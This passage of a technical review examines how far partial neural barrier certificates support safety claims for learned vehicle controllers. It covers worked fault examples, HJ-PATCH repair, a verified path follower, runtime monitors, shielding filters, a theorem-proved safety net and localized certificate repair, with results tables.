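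A low share may therefore mean a dangerous controller, a badly fitted function or a coarse grid. It would be more informative to report separately the shares that the check proves safe, proves to be in violation and leaves undecided. Ren and colleagues' method can distinguish proof from violation for ReLU barriers when the equations are known. Qin and colleagues collect counterexamples for retraining, but they don't report how much of the final 13.6% or 8.86% consists of counterexamples. Their sampled check may also pass a cell that contains a violation.

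### From a share of the boundary to a risk

If every certified cell is correct, the vehicle can leave the safe set only through C. This shows where exits can happen but not how many there will be, because trajectories from much of the interior can leave through a small gap.

To see this, give the worked example a steering fault that adds a constant c to the turning rate:

d' = sin θ,  θ' = −d − 2θ + c

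The vehicle now settles at d = c and θ = 0, where both rates are zero. The original ellipse reaches to d = 0.408 at θ = 0. Two slightly different faults give these results, with starting states spread evenly over the ellipse:

| | c = 0.40 rad/s | c = 0.42 rad/s |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the boundary where B' > 0 | 88.5% | 87.5% |
| Starting states from which the vehicle leaves the ellipse | about 5% | 100% |
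| Initial rate of exits | 1.4% per second | 1.8% per second |
| Final distance from the path | 0.40 m, inside | 0.42 m, outside |

The shares differ by one percentage point and are close to the 86.4% and 91.14% of the real experiments. But 95% of starting states are safe with the smaller fault and none with the larger one. A short test would hardly reveal this difference, because with c = 0.42 a vehicle that starts on the path takes about five seconds to leave the ellipse. Qin and colleagues' test simulated only several time steps.

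A risk figure requires a distribution of starting states and a length of drive T. Let R_T be the set of states from which the controller takes the vehicle out through C within time T. Then

probability of leaving within T = probability that the drive starts in R_T

The second row of the table shows this for the example with T unlimited. Computing R_T requires following the motion backwards from C, while simulating many drives gives a statistical estimate of the probability.

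The rate at which vehicles leave can also be written as an integral over the part of the boundary where B' is negative:

exits per second = ∫ ρ(x) · |L_f B(x)| / |∇B(x)| dS

Here ρ is the density of vehicles at each boundary state, the fraction is the speed at which they cross, and dS is a small piece of boundary. The certified share depends only on dS. An uncertified stretch of any length adds no exits if no vehicle approaches it, and even a short one can account for all the exits if the controller steers every vehicle there. The density also changes during a drive, and in the example it builds up near the gap, so every vehicle ends up outside although the initial exit rate is 1.8% per second.

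The certified share depends on the units chosen for d and θ. For c = 0.42, the uncertified part is 12.5% of the boundary with d in metres and θ in radians. It approaches 11% if changes in d dominate the boundary's length and 14% if changes in θ do. A vehicle can also leave the safe set without leaving the lane, as the faulty vehicle does when it comes to rest 0.42 m from the path. A complete risk figure would therefore also need the probability that leaving the safe set takes the vehicle more than 0.5 m from the path.

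For stability, by contrast, a small violation can be harmless. In *Almost Lyapunov Functions for Nonlinear Systems*, Liu, Liberzon and Zharnitsky (2018) study functions that should decrease as the system moves towards a target state but may increase on part of the state space. They prove that trajectories still approach a small neighbourhood of the target if the violating region is small enough and the system has no other resting point. The function's value can rise a little in the violating region and fall again afterwards, whereas a trajectory that crosses the boundary set by a barrier function has already failed. The theorem also doesn't apply to the faulty vehicle with c = 0.42, because that vehicle has a resting point away from the path.

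### How much damage a small error can do

In *Patching Approximately Safe Value Functions Leveraging Local Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Tonkens, Toofanian and colleagues (2023) tested barrier functions used as filters, which correct a controller's commands. In a two-component model of adaptive cruise control, they distorted a correct barrier function along part of its boundary to imitate a learning error. They then simulated 100 trajectories that would have failed without a filter, and 51 still failed with the distorted function.

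Their method, HJ-PATCH, repairs such functions on a grid:

1. Select the cells near the boundary, leaving out any that are already certified.
2. Lower B in each selected cell where it would fall even under the best allowed control.
3. Select the cells that changed and their neighbours, as long as they are near the new boundary.
4. Repeat until nothing changes.

If the grid is fine enough, the repair leaves the largest part of the original safe set in which some control can keep the system. After the repair, none of the 100 trajectories failed. The repair took less than 1% of the cell updates that a calculation on the full grid needed. The certified share has a practical use here, because each certified cell saves work at the start.

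The procedure would also work for a fixed controller if step 2 used that controller's command instead of the best one. For the faulty vehicle, it would keep about 95% of the ellipse with c = 0.40 and none of it with c = 0.42. The surviving fraction therefore measures what the certified share leaves out. But the procedure requires the vehicle's equations and a grid over the full state.

Tonkens and co-authors also trained barriers for simulated quadcopters, each together with a neural controller, and tested them as filters for that controller and for a standard linear one. The percentages of trajectories that became unsafe were:

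| | Neural controller | Linear controller |
|---|---|---|
| Four state components, learned barrier | 66.1% | 52.7% |
| Four state components, after HJ-PATCH | 4.4% | 4.2% |
| Six state components, learned barrier | 2.3% | 57.3% |
| Six state components, after HJ-PATCH | 0.5% | 0.7% |

In the six-component test, the same learned barrier looks nearly safe with the controller trained alongside it and useless with the other controller. The same effect is likely in Qin and colleagues' comparison, although the four-component test shows that it isn't universal. The repair kept more than 90% of the cells in common with the learned six-component set but reduced failures under the linear controller from 57.3% to 0.7%. The paper doesn't give certified shares for these barriers, so we can't tell from it what failure rate corresponds to a share of, say, 91%. The remaining failures probably occur because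 the grids were too coarse for the guarantee to hold between their points.

Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly*, have since run this kind of repair on real ground vehicles and quadcopters. They also distinguish two ways a barrier can be wrong. Its set may include failure states, or the system may be unable to stay in the set. The certified share measures only the system's ability to stay in the set.

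### A verified path follower on a 1/8-scale vehicle

A path-following controller with a complete proof ran on hardware in the same year as Qin and colleagues' paper. In *Verified Path Following Using Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Reed, Berger and colleagues trained a network V that is zero on the path and positive elsewhere. At every state in a given region, some steering command makes V decrease. The vehicle can therefore stay inside any set V ≤ c that lies within the region, so c − V serves as a control barrier function.

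The proof uses the kinematic equations for d and θ on a straight path at constant speed. Training continued until a solver confirmed that no counterexamples remained at states between 0.2 and 0.8 from the origin, measured in d and θ together. The certificate either holds for that whole region or fails, and here it held. The proof doesn't cover states closer than 0.2 to the origin, so it guarantees that the vehicle gets near the path but not that it converges to it.

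The extension to bends uses spare steering. Let u_req be the largest steering angle that V requires on a straight path, u_max the steering limit, and d_max the largest distance error in the region. On a bend, the vehicle can steer a little more to cancel the effect of the curvature, and V still decreases if

|κ| ≤ (tan u_max − tan u_req) / (L + d_max)

With a limit of 45 degrees, L = 0.3 m and d_max = 0.8 m, Reed and colleagues calculate a maximum curvature of 0.774 per metre, or a minimum radius of about 1.3 m. The test vehicle's wheelbase is 0.34 m, which raises the minimum radius to about 1.4 m. The radius of their curved manoeuvre never fell below 2.5 m, so the difference did not affect it.

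The test vehicle drove at 0.5 m/s and received its position over Wi-Fi from motion-capture cameras in the room. At this speed even the tightest permitted bend requires a sideways acceleration of only about 0.2 m/s², so the no-slip model is realistic. In the straight-path test the vehicle started with distance errors of up to 0.4 m and angle errors of 0.4 radians in either direction. It converged to the path even from starting states outside the guaranteed set. When the vehicle starts on the path with θ = −0.4, the certificate limits the deviation to 48 cm on one side and 44 cm on the other.

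The driving program differs slightly from the controller covered by the proof. Choosing the command that reduces V fastest always produced full steering left or right, and the real vehicle overshot the path. Reed and colleagues therefore had the program simulate 31 steering angles one step ahead and choose the one with the lowest sum of V and a steering penalty. If the penalty is too large, the program can choose a command that lets V rise, and the guarantee no longer applies.

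In simulation, they placed an obstacle just outside the guaranteed set and ran each controller 50 times from slightly varied starting states:

| Controller | Runs that avoided the obstacle | Average steady error | Average computation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering chosen with V | 50 | 0.0003 m | 0.75 ms |
| Controller trained together with V | 50 | 0.0171 m | 0.08 ms |
| Model-predictive, low steering cost | 50 | 0.0046 m | 102 ms |
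| Model-predictive, high steering cost | 12 | 0.0569 m | 99 ms |

Hitting an obstacle is a failure for any controller, unlike leaving a learned set. One of the two model-predictive controllers avoided the obstacle every time without a certificate. On a circle with a 4 m radius, the controller that used V had the smallest steady error, but it was still 16 cm.

Compared with Qin and colleagues' results, this test offers a full proof for a simple model and evidence from a real vehicle, but only at walking pace. It also uses the certificate to choose steering commands, so it doesn't assess a finished controller that someone else trained. Reed and colleagues report that training sometimes failed to converge for larger regions, and they note that the guarantee is only as good as the vehicle model.

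### Replication and later work

No one appears to have independently replicated the three vehicle experiments. The repository for the 2022 paper contains the parameters of the kinematic and dynamic models, but not the training and verification code, which will be added later according to the repository's description. An earlier repository, listed in Ecosyste.ms' *Learning Barrier Certificates for Neural Path Tracking Control of Self Driving Vehicles*, adds pseudocode, hyperparameters and more figures. Neither repository had any forks (copies made by other developers to work on) when the site indexed them. Someone repeating the work would have to rebuild the controllers, the labelling and the check, and small choices such as how to scale the state components could change the certified shares.

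Qin's later research moved away from partial certificates. *SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024), with Qin as joint first author, trains ReLU control barrier functions so that checking them exactly takes less computation. The training loss penalises differences in which units are active at neighbouring boundary states, so the boundary has fewer flat pieces. The verifier runs quick sufficient tests on each piece before checking the exact conditions. The result is a proof or a counterexample instead of a certified share, but the method needs the system's equations.

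Qin's doctoral dissertation, *Learning-Based Certification for Learning-Based Control* (2025), presents this exact method alongside the certification of fixed neural controllers. It also covers constrained reinforcement learning, tested on fairness tasks, and a tree search for safety violations. The abstract mentions autonomous driving as a motivation but describes no new vehicle experiment.

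## Using the certificate while the vehicle drives

An almost-barrier leaves part of the safety boundary uncertified, but the check records which part, so a program in the vehicle can react before the vehicle gets there. Qin and colleagues propose a monitor that warns a human driver whenever the vehicle could reach an uncertified part within 50 time steps, assuming worst-case road curvature.

### Working backwards from the gaps

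They call the calculation backward reachability analysis and give no algorithm. In its standard form, it starts from the uncertified boundary cells, R₀. Let F(x, κ) be the state one step after x on a road of curvature κ, with the learned controller driving. Each round adds the states that are one step further away:

R_(k+1) = R_k together with every x for which F(x, κ) is in R_k for some permitted κ

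After 50 rounds, R₅₀ contains every state from which some sequence of permitted curvatures takes the vehicle to a gap within 50 steps. R₅₀ can be computed before the drive, so on the road the monitor only looks up whether the current state is in it.

The paper doesn't state the length of a step. If a step were 0.05 s, for example, 50 steps would last 2.5 s. A car braking at 8 m/s² takes 2.5 s to stop from 20 m/s, so the driver would have no time to react before braking. From 10 m/s, the car would stop in 1.25 s, leaving the driver 1.25 s to react. If a step were 0.02 s, 50 steps would last only 1 s.

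The vehicle from the worked example with the steering fault of 0.42 rad/s starts on the path and leaves the ellipse after about five seconds. A monitor with a 2.5 s window warns about halfway through this time, near d = 0.30 and θ = 0.08, where B is still 0.17. Qin and colleagues draw their warning states on a single level curve of B inside the safe set, which the vehicle has to cross on its way out. The monitor has to keep checking after this crossing, because the faulty vehicle crosses the curve B = 0.3 about 3.4 s before it leaves the ellipse, too early for a warning with a 2.5 s window.

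The monitor is sound if the vehicle can never leave the safe set without a warning. This requires R₀ to contain every boundary state where the vehicle can cross. If the sampled check has passed a cell that contains a violation, the monitor won't warn near that violation. F must also cover everything that could happen in one step. If the barrier's only inputs are d and θ, the warning set must include every pair that can occur with a speed and yaw rate that lead to a gap. The permitted curvatures must include those of the actual road. If the sensors are inaccurate, the monitor must warn when any state consistent with the measurement is in R₅₀.

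A correct warning is useful only if the driver or fallback controller can recover from the vehicle's state at that moment. The barrier function doesn't show whether they can, because it describes the learned controller.

The monitor will also give false alarms, because some uncertified cells are harmless and the worst case allows the road to switch from a sharp left bend to a sharp right bend between two steps. A map of the road ahead would rule out most such sequences. Qin and colleagues illustrate the monitor with one plot and don't report how often it would warn during a drive.

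### Verifying only the near future

Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, work forwards from the current state, whereas working backwards requires checking the whole boundary first. At each observation, their monitor calculates a region that is certain to contain the system's state for the next few seconds, and verifies the barrier conditions only there. If the conditions fail anywhere in the region, the monitor issues a warning and can trigger a fail-safe response.

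The monitor must finish each check before it next observes the state. If it observes the state every ε seconds and the fail-safe response, such as stopping, takes h seconds, each check must cover the 2ε + h seconds after the observation. The result can arrive up to ε seconds after the observation, and the monitor relies on it for another ε seconds until the next result is ready, when it must still cover the h seconds of the response. With ε = 0.1 s and h = 2.5 s, the monitor has less than 0.1 s to verify the next 2.7 s.

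Checking the certificate while the vehicle drives takes less computation than checking the full state space, because a trajectory passes through only a tiny part of that space. With 100 grid points per axis, a five-dimensional state space needs 10 billion points, whereas a trajectory about as long as one axis needs 100. The actual reduction is smaller because the trajectory isn't known in advance. The monitor therefore has to check a region with as many dimensions as the state, and this region grows with the prediction time.

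Henzinger and colleagues implemented the monitor for ReLU barriers, whose boundaries consist of flat pieces. The program expands the predicted region step by step, using known limits on the control commands. If the region contains no unsafe state, nothing more needs checking. Otherwise, the program traces the boundary from piece to piece, as Ren and colleagues' program does, but checks only the pieces that the region touches.

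What the monitor checks is ambiguous. The paper's condition on each piece includes the controller's own command, but the monitor treats the controller as a black box and has access only to the limits on its commands. Requiring the condition to hold for every command within these limits would be sound but very strict. Requiring it to hold for just one command would only verify a control barrier function.

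The test was a simulated satellite that approaches another while staying within its line of sight. The state has six components, and the controller acts every 0.1 s. Henzinger and colleagues trained four barrier networks and compared full verification by SEEV, the tool that Qin helped develop, with monitored runs from 323 random starting states:

| Hidden layers and units in each | Full verification | Runs with a warning, looking 4 s ahead | Runs with a warning, looking 20 s ahead |
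|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 8 | valid, 50 s | 0 | 0 |
| 4 layers of 8 | valid, 253 s | 0 | 0 |
| 8 layers of 16 | no result after 2 h | 5 | 164 |
| 16 layers of 16 | invalid, 6 s | 5 | 181 |

The monitor found violations in the network that SEEV could not decide. A warning means that the certificate fails somewhere in the predicted region. The satellite may never reach that point, so the large numbers in the last column don't mean that half the runs were dangerous. The average check took less than 16 ms, well within the control interval, but the guarantee requires every check to finish in time, and the average doesn't show that they all did.

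The test used a satellite, not a road vehicle. The satellite's equations are linear, so its future states are easy to enclose, but a car with tire slip would need a more elaborate prediction. Henzinger and colleagues also note that checks take longer near the boundary, where the region touches many pieces. A fail-safe response is also most likely to come too late there.

### Correcting the steering

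A safety filter goes further than a warning and replaces dangerous commands. Ferlez, Elnaggar and colleagues (2020), in *ShieldNN*, built one for the kinematic bicycle model and a round, stationary obstacle. It works with any controller and changes only unsafe steering commands, which it moves into the safe range. Their barrier function is

B = (σ cos(ξ/2) + 1 − σ)/r̄ − 1/r

where r is the distance to the obstacle's centre and r̄ the smallest distance allowed. The angle ξ is 0 when the vehicle points directly away from the obstacle and π when it points straight at it. The constant σ, between 0 and 1, sets how much extra room the vehicle needs when it points towards the obstacle. With the values used in the tests, r̄ = 4 m and σ = 0.48, B is zero at 4 m for a vehicle pointing away, 4.7 m for one pointing sideways, and 7.7 m for one pointing at the obstacle.

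A program first verifies that at every angle ξ, some permitted steering angle satisfies the barrier condition. It then constructs the filter, a ReLU network, from straight lines that approximate the limits of the safe steering range. The filter therefore needs no training. To keep the filter simple, Ferlez and colleagues apply the limits for the minimum distance at every distance. They prove that this is safe, though it makes the filter intervene earlier than necessary.

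Speed doesn't appear in B, so the filter steers but never brakes. In the kinematic model this is enough, because a vehicle that cannot slip turns equally tightly at any speed. For a vehicle pointing straight at the obstacle, the condition requires at least 42 degrees of steering, out of a maximum of 45. But at 40 km/h, the target speed in the tests, steering that sharply would take a sideways acceleration of about 25 m/s², three times what ordinary tires can provide.

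The tests took place in CARLA, on a curved road with pedestrians standing on it. Ferlez and colleagues trained three controllers with PPO and drove each 200 times with the filter and 200 times without it:

| Controller trained with | Drives that hit a pedestrian, no filter | Drives that hit a pedestrian, with filter |
|---|---|---|
| No pedestrians, no filter | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Pedestrians, no filter | 8.5% | 0% |
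| Pedestrians and filter | 44% | 0% |

They attribute the remaining collisions to differences between the bicycle model and CARLA's vehicle. The filter is designed to keep a distance of 4 m, which probably helped because a collision is possible only within 2.3 m.

The controller trained with the filter collected 28% more reward than the one trained among pedestrians without it. But when the filter was removed, it hit pedestrians five times as often, presumably because it had never needed to avoid them itself. So a good record with a filter is not evidence that the controller itself is safe. The controller that used the filter also hit the curb more often, in 30% of drives at the end of training, compared with 8% for the one trained among pedestrians without it. The barrier function includes the obstacle but not the edge of the road.

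### A new certificate every two seconds

Instead of relying on one barrier function for every situation, Abate, Bogomolov and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reach Set Computation via Neural Barrier Certificates*, compute a new one for each short stretch of driving. Their car model has a position and a heading, and takes speed and turning rate as commands. Every two seconds, the program goes through these steps:

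1. The normal controller proposes a speed and a turning rate.
2. The program simulates drives from a small box around the car's position and draws an octagon around them.
3. A neural network, trained in advance, supplies the coefficients of a quadratic barrier function for this box.
4. The solver dReal checks that the function is valid within the octagon and separates the car from all obstacles.
5. If the check fails, a second controller steers away from the obstacle, and the program checks its commands in the same way. If that fails too, the car stops.

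dReal checks each function before the car relies on it, so an incorrect output from the network cannot cause a false guarantee. A failed check may be a false alarm, in which case the car turns away or stops unnecessarily.

The network learned from 5,414 valid certificates generated by FOSSIL, a tool that trains barrier functions and proves them valid with a solver. When run directly, FOSSIL found a certificate within two seconds in 78 of 100 cases and found none within 200 seconds in three. The new method raised the success rate to 99% and took less than 0.7 seconds per certificate, after about ten hours of offline preparation. In one simulated drive with ten checks, the normal controller's commands failed two checks, and the second controller took over.

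Abate and colleagues state that the guarantee holds only while the car stays inside the octagon. Since the octagon comes from a finite number of simulated drives, the car could in principle leave through its edge without crossing the barrier. The program also has to allow for the distance the car travels during the calculation, which can be up to 7 m at 10 m/s. In the model, the car can stop instantly, so a real car would also need a certificate for the braking distance.

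### A proof written by people

A safety filter can work without a neural barrier. In *Formally Verified Safety Net for Waypoint Navigation Neural Network Controllers*, Kopylov, Mitsch and colleagues defined the safe states by hand for the autonomous Polaris MRZR, a US Army vehicle. Its neural controller drives to a series of waypoints, each with a position, a heading and a speed limit. Their proof uses KeYmaera X, an interactive theorem prover, in which people direct the argument and the program checks every step.

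The usual coordinates led to formulas too large to work with, so Kopylov and colleagues describe the vehicle by the centres of its tightest left and right turns. The vehicle has reached a waypoint when both centres are close to where they would be if it were at the waypoint with the right heading. In these coordinates, the definition of a safe state splits into parts that each involve only two numbers.

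Two theorems have been proved. The first is that a safe command keeps the vehicle in a safe state for as long as the command is meant to last. The second is that in every safe state, either the vehicle has reached the waypoint or a safe command exists. A companion tool, ModelPlex, turns the definitions of safe states and commands into inequalities that the vehicle's computer can evaluate almost instantly. If the network's command violates them, the computer substitutes a safe one. The network's weights don't appear in the proof, so engineers can retrain the network without redoing the proof.

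In a simple simulation, the network reached more than 99% of the feasible waypoints, and the safety net worked. The real vehicle responded to commands more slowly and less accurately. Kopylov and colleagues retrained the network in a more realistic simulator, and Army evaluators found that it followed the path more closely than the old controller, but that the vehicle didn't feel sufficiently in control at high speed. The safety net could not be carried over from the simple simulation, because the proof assumes that steering takes effect immediately. The second theorem also allows the safe command to last for an arbitrarily short time, but a computer that acts at fixed intervals needs a safe command that lasts a whole interval.

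The proof took several person-months, and Kopylov and colleagues doubt that the same manual approach would work for a model with friction and steering delays. Their first definition of a safe state was also too strict and rejected many waypoints from the vehicle's route planner.

### Repairing a certificate after a change

A barrier function B trained before the drive is based on a fixed set of unsafe states. If a new obstacle appears within the safe set, B is positive at states that are now unsafe, so the certificate no longer shows that the vehicle avoids them.

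In the worked example, if something blocks the lane beyond d = 0.3 m on a straight path, we can replace 0.5 with 0.18 in the formula for B to get a smaller ellipse that extends only to 0.3 m. The smaller ellipse is also forward invariant, because B rises at every state except the centre, so a vehicle already inside it stays clear of the obstacle. This may not work for a neural barrier, because B can fall in the interior of the safe set.

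Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, change the certificate only near the obstacle. They put a box around it, by default extending beyond it on each side by twice its width. Outside the box, the old controller and barrier function stay in use. Inside, a new barrier function B_new applies, and three stages try to find it:

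1. Keep the controller and all layers of an existing barrier network except the last. A linear program recalculates the last layer's weights so that the conditions hold at grid points, with a margin that covers the states in between.
2. If no such weights exist, adjust the controller inside the box to reduce the remaining violations, and solve the linear program again after each adjustment.
3. If this doesn't succeed in time, train a new controller and a new barrier network for the box.

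The two functions also have to fit together at the edge of the box, or the vehicle could go from a state with positive B to one with negative B_new. The method works in discrete time steps and, with the signs used here, lets the barrier value fall to no less than a fraction λ of its previous value in each step. For vehicles entering the box, it therefore requires

α · (lowest B_new just after entry) ≥ λ · (highest B just before entry)

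where α is a positive scaling factor. A similar condition applies on the way out. If both hold, the system avoids the old and new unsafe states for all time.

Stage 1 cannot succeed if the controller drives into the obstacle, because no valid barrier function exists in that case. In the tests, it failed for the first obstacle in all four systems. For each later obstacle, Lv and colleagues started from the controller and barrier function of the previous box, which they had already adapted to an obstacle, and stage 1 was usually enough. The table gives the total repair times, with the successful stage in brackets:

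| System | Retraining everything, first obstacle | Repair, first obstacle | Repair, second obstacle | Repair, third obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 1,516 s | 68 s (2) | 14 s (1) | 14 s (1) |
| B2 | 1,310 s | 50 s (2) | 54 s (2) | 11 s (1) |
| Mountain Car | 1,114 s | 322 s (3) | 29 s (1) | 29 s (1) |
| Pendulum | no result after 2 h | 932 s (3) | 83 s (1) | 86 s (1) |

Retraining everything did not succeed within two hours for any second or third obstacle. Lv and colleagues report that retraining succeeded in only three cases, where repair was 3.5 to 26 times as fast, or 17.3 times on average. After five obstacles, the repaired controllers collected 16.2% less reward on average than the originals.

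When the box's margin was 60% of the default, it left too little room for Mountain Car and the pendulum, and the first two stages failed. At 140%, both systems needed stage 3, which took about 7 minutes for Mountain Car and about 14 minutes for the pendulum.

Lv and colleagues also compared repair with shielding, which corrects commands during the drive. Across 200 runs of B1 with three obstacles, repair took 96 s and every run succeeded, while shielding took 573 s and 97% of runs succeeded. Repair is worthwhile when an obstacle stays in place and the vehicle passes it repeatedly, as in a mine. For obstacles that soon disappear, they consider shielding the better choice.

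None of the four systems is a road vehicle. B1 and B2 are small mathematical benchmarks, and Mountain Car is a toy problem in which a car builds momentum to climb a hill. On a road, even a 14-second repair would be too slow for an obstacle directly ahead, because a car at 20 m/s covers 280 m in that time. The car would have to stop or use a fallback controller until the repair finished.

Repairing Qin and colleagues' barriers in this way would also require adding the vehicle's position along the path as an input. Without it, a car parked at one point on the road would block the same range of d everywhere. The repair requires known equations and Lipschitz constants, and it doesn't account for sensor or model errors. A wet road would be even harder to handle, because it changes the vehicle's motion at every state and leaves no small region to repair.
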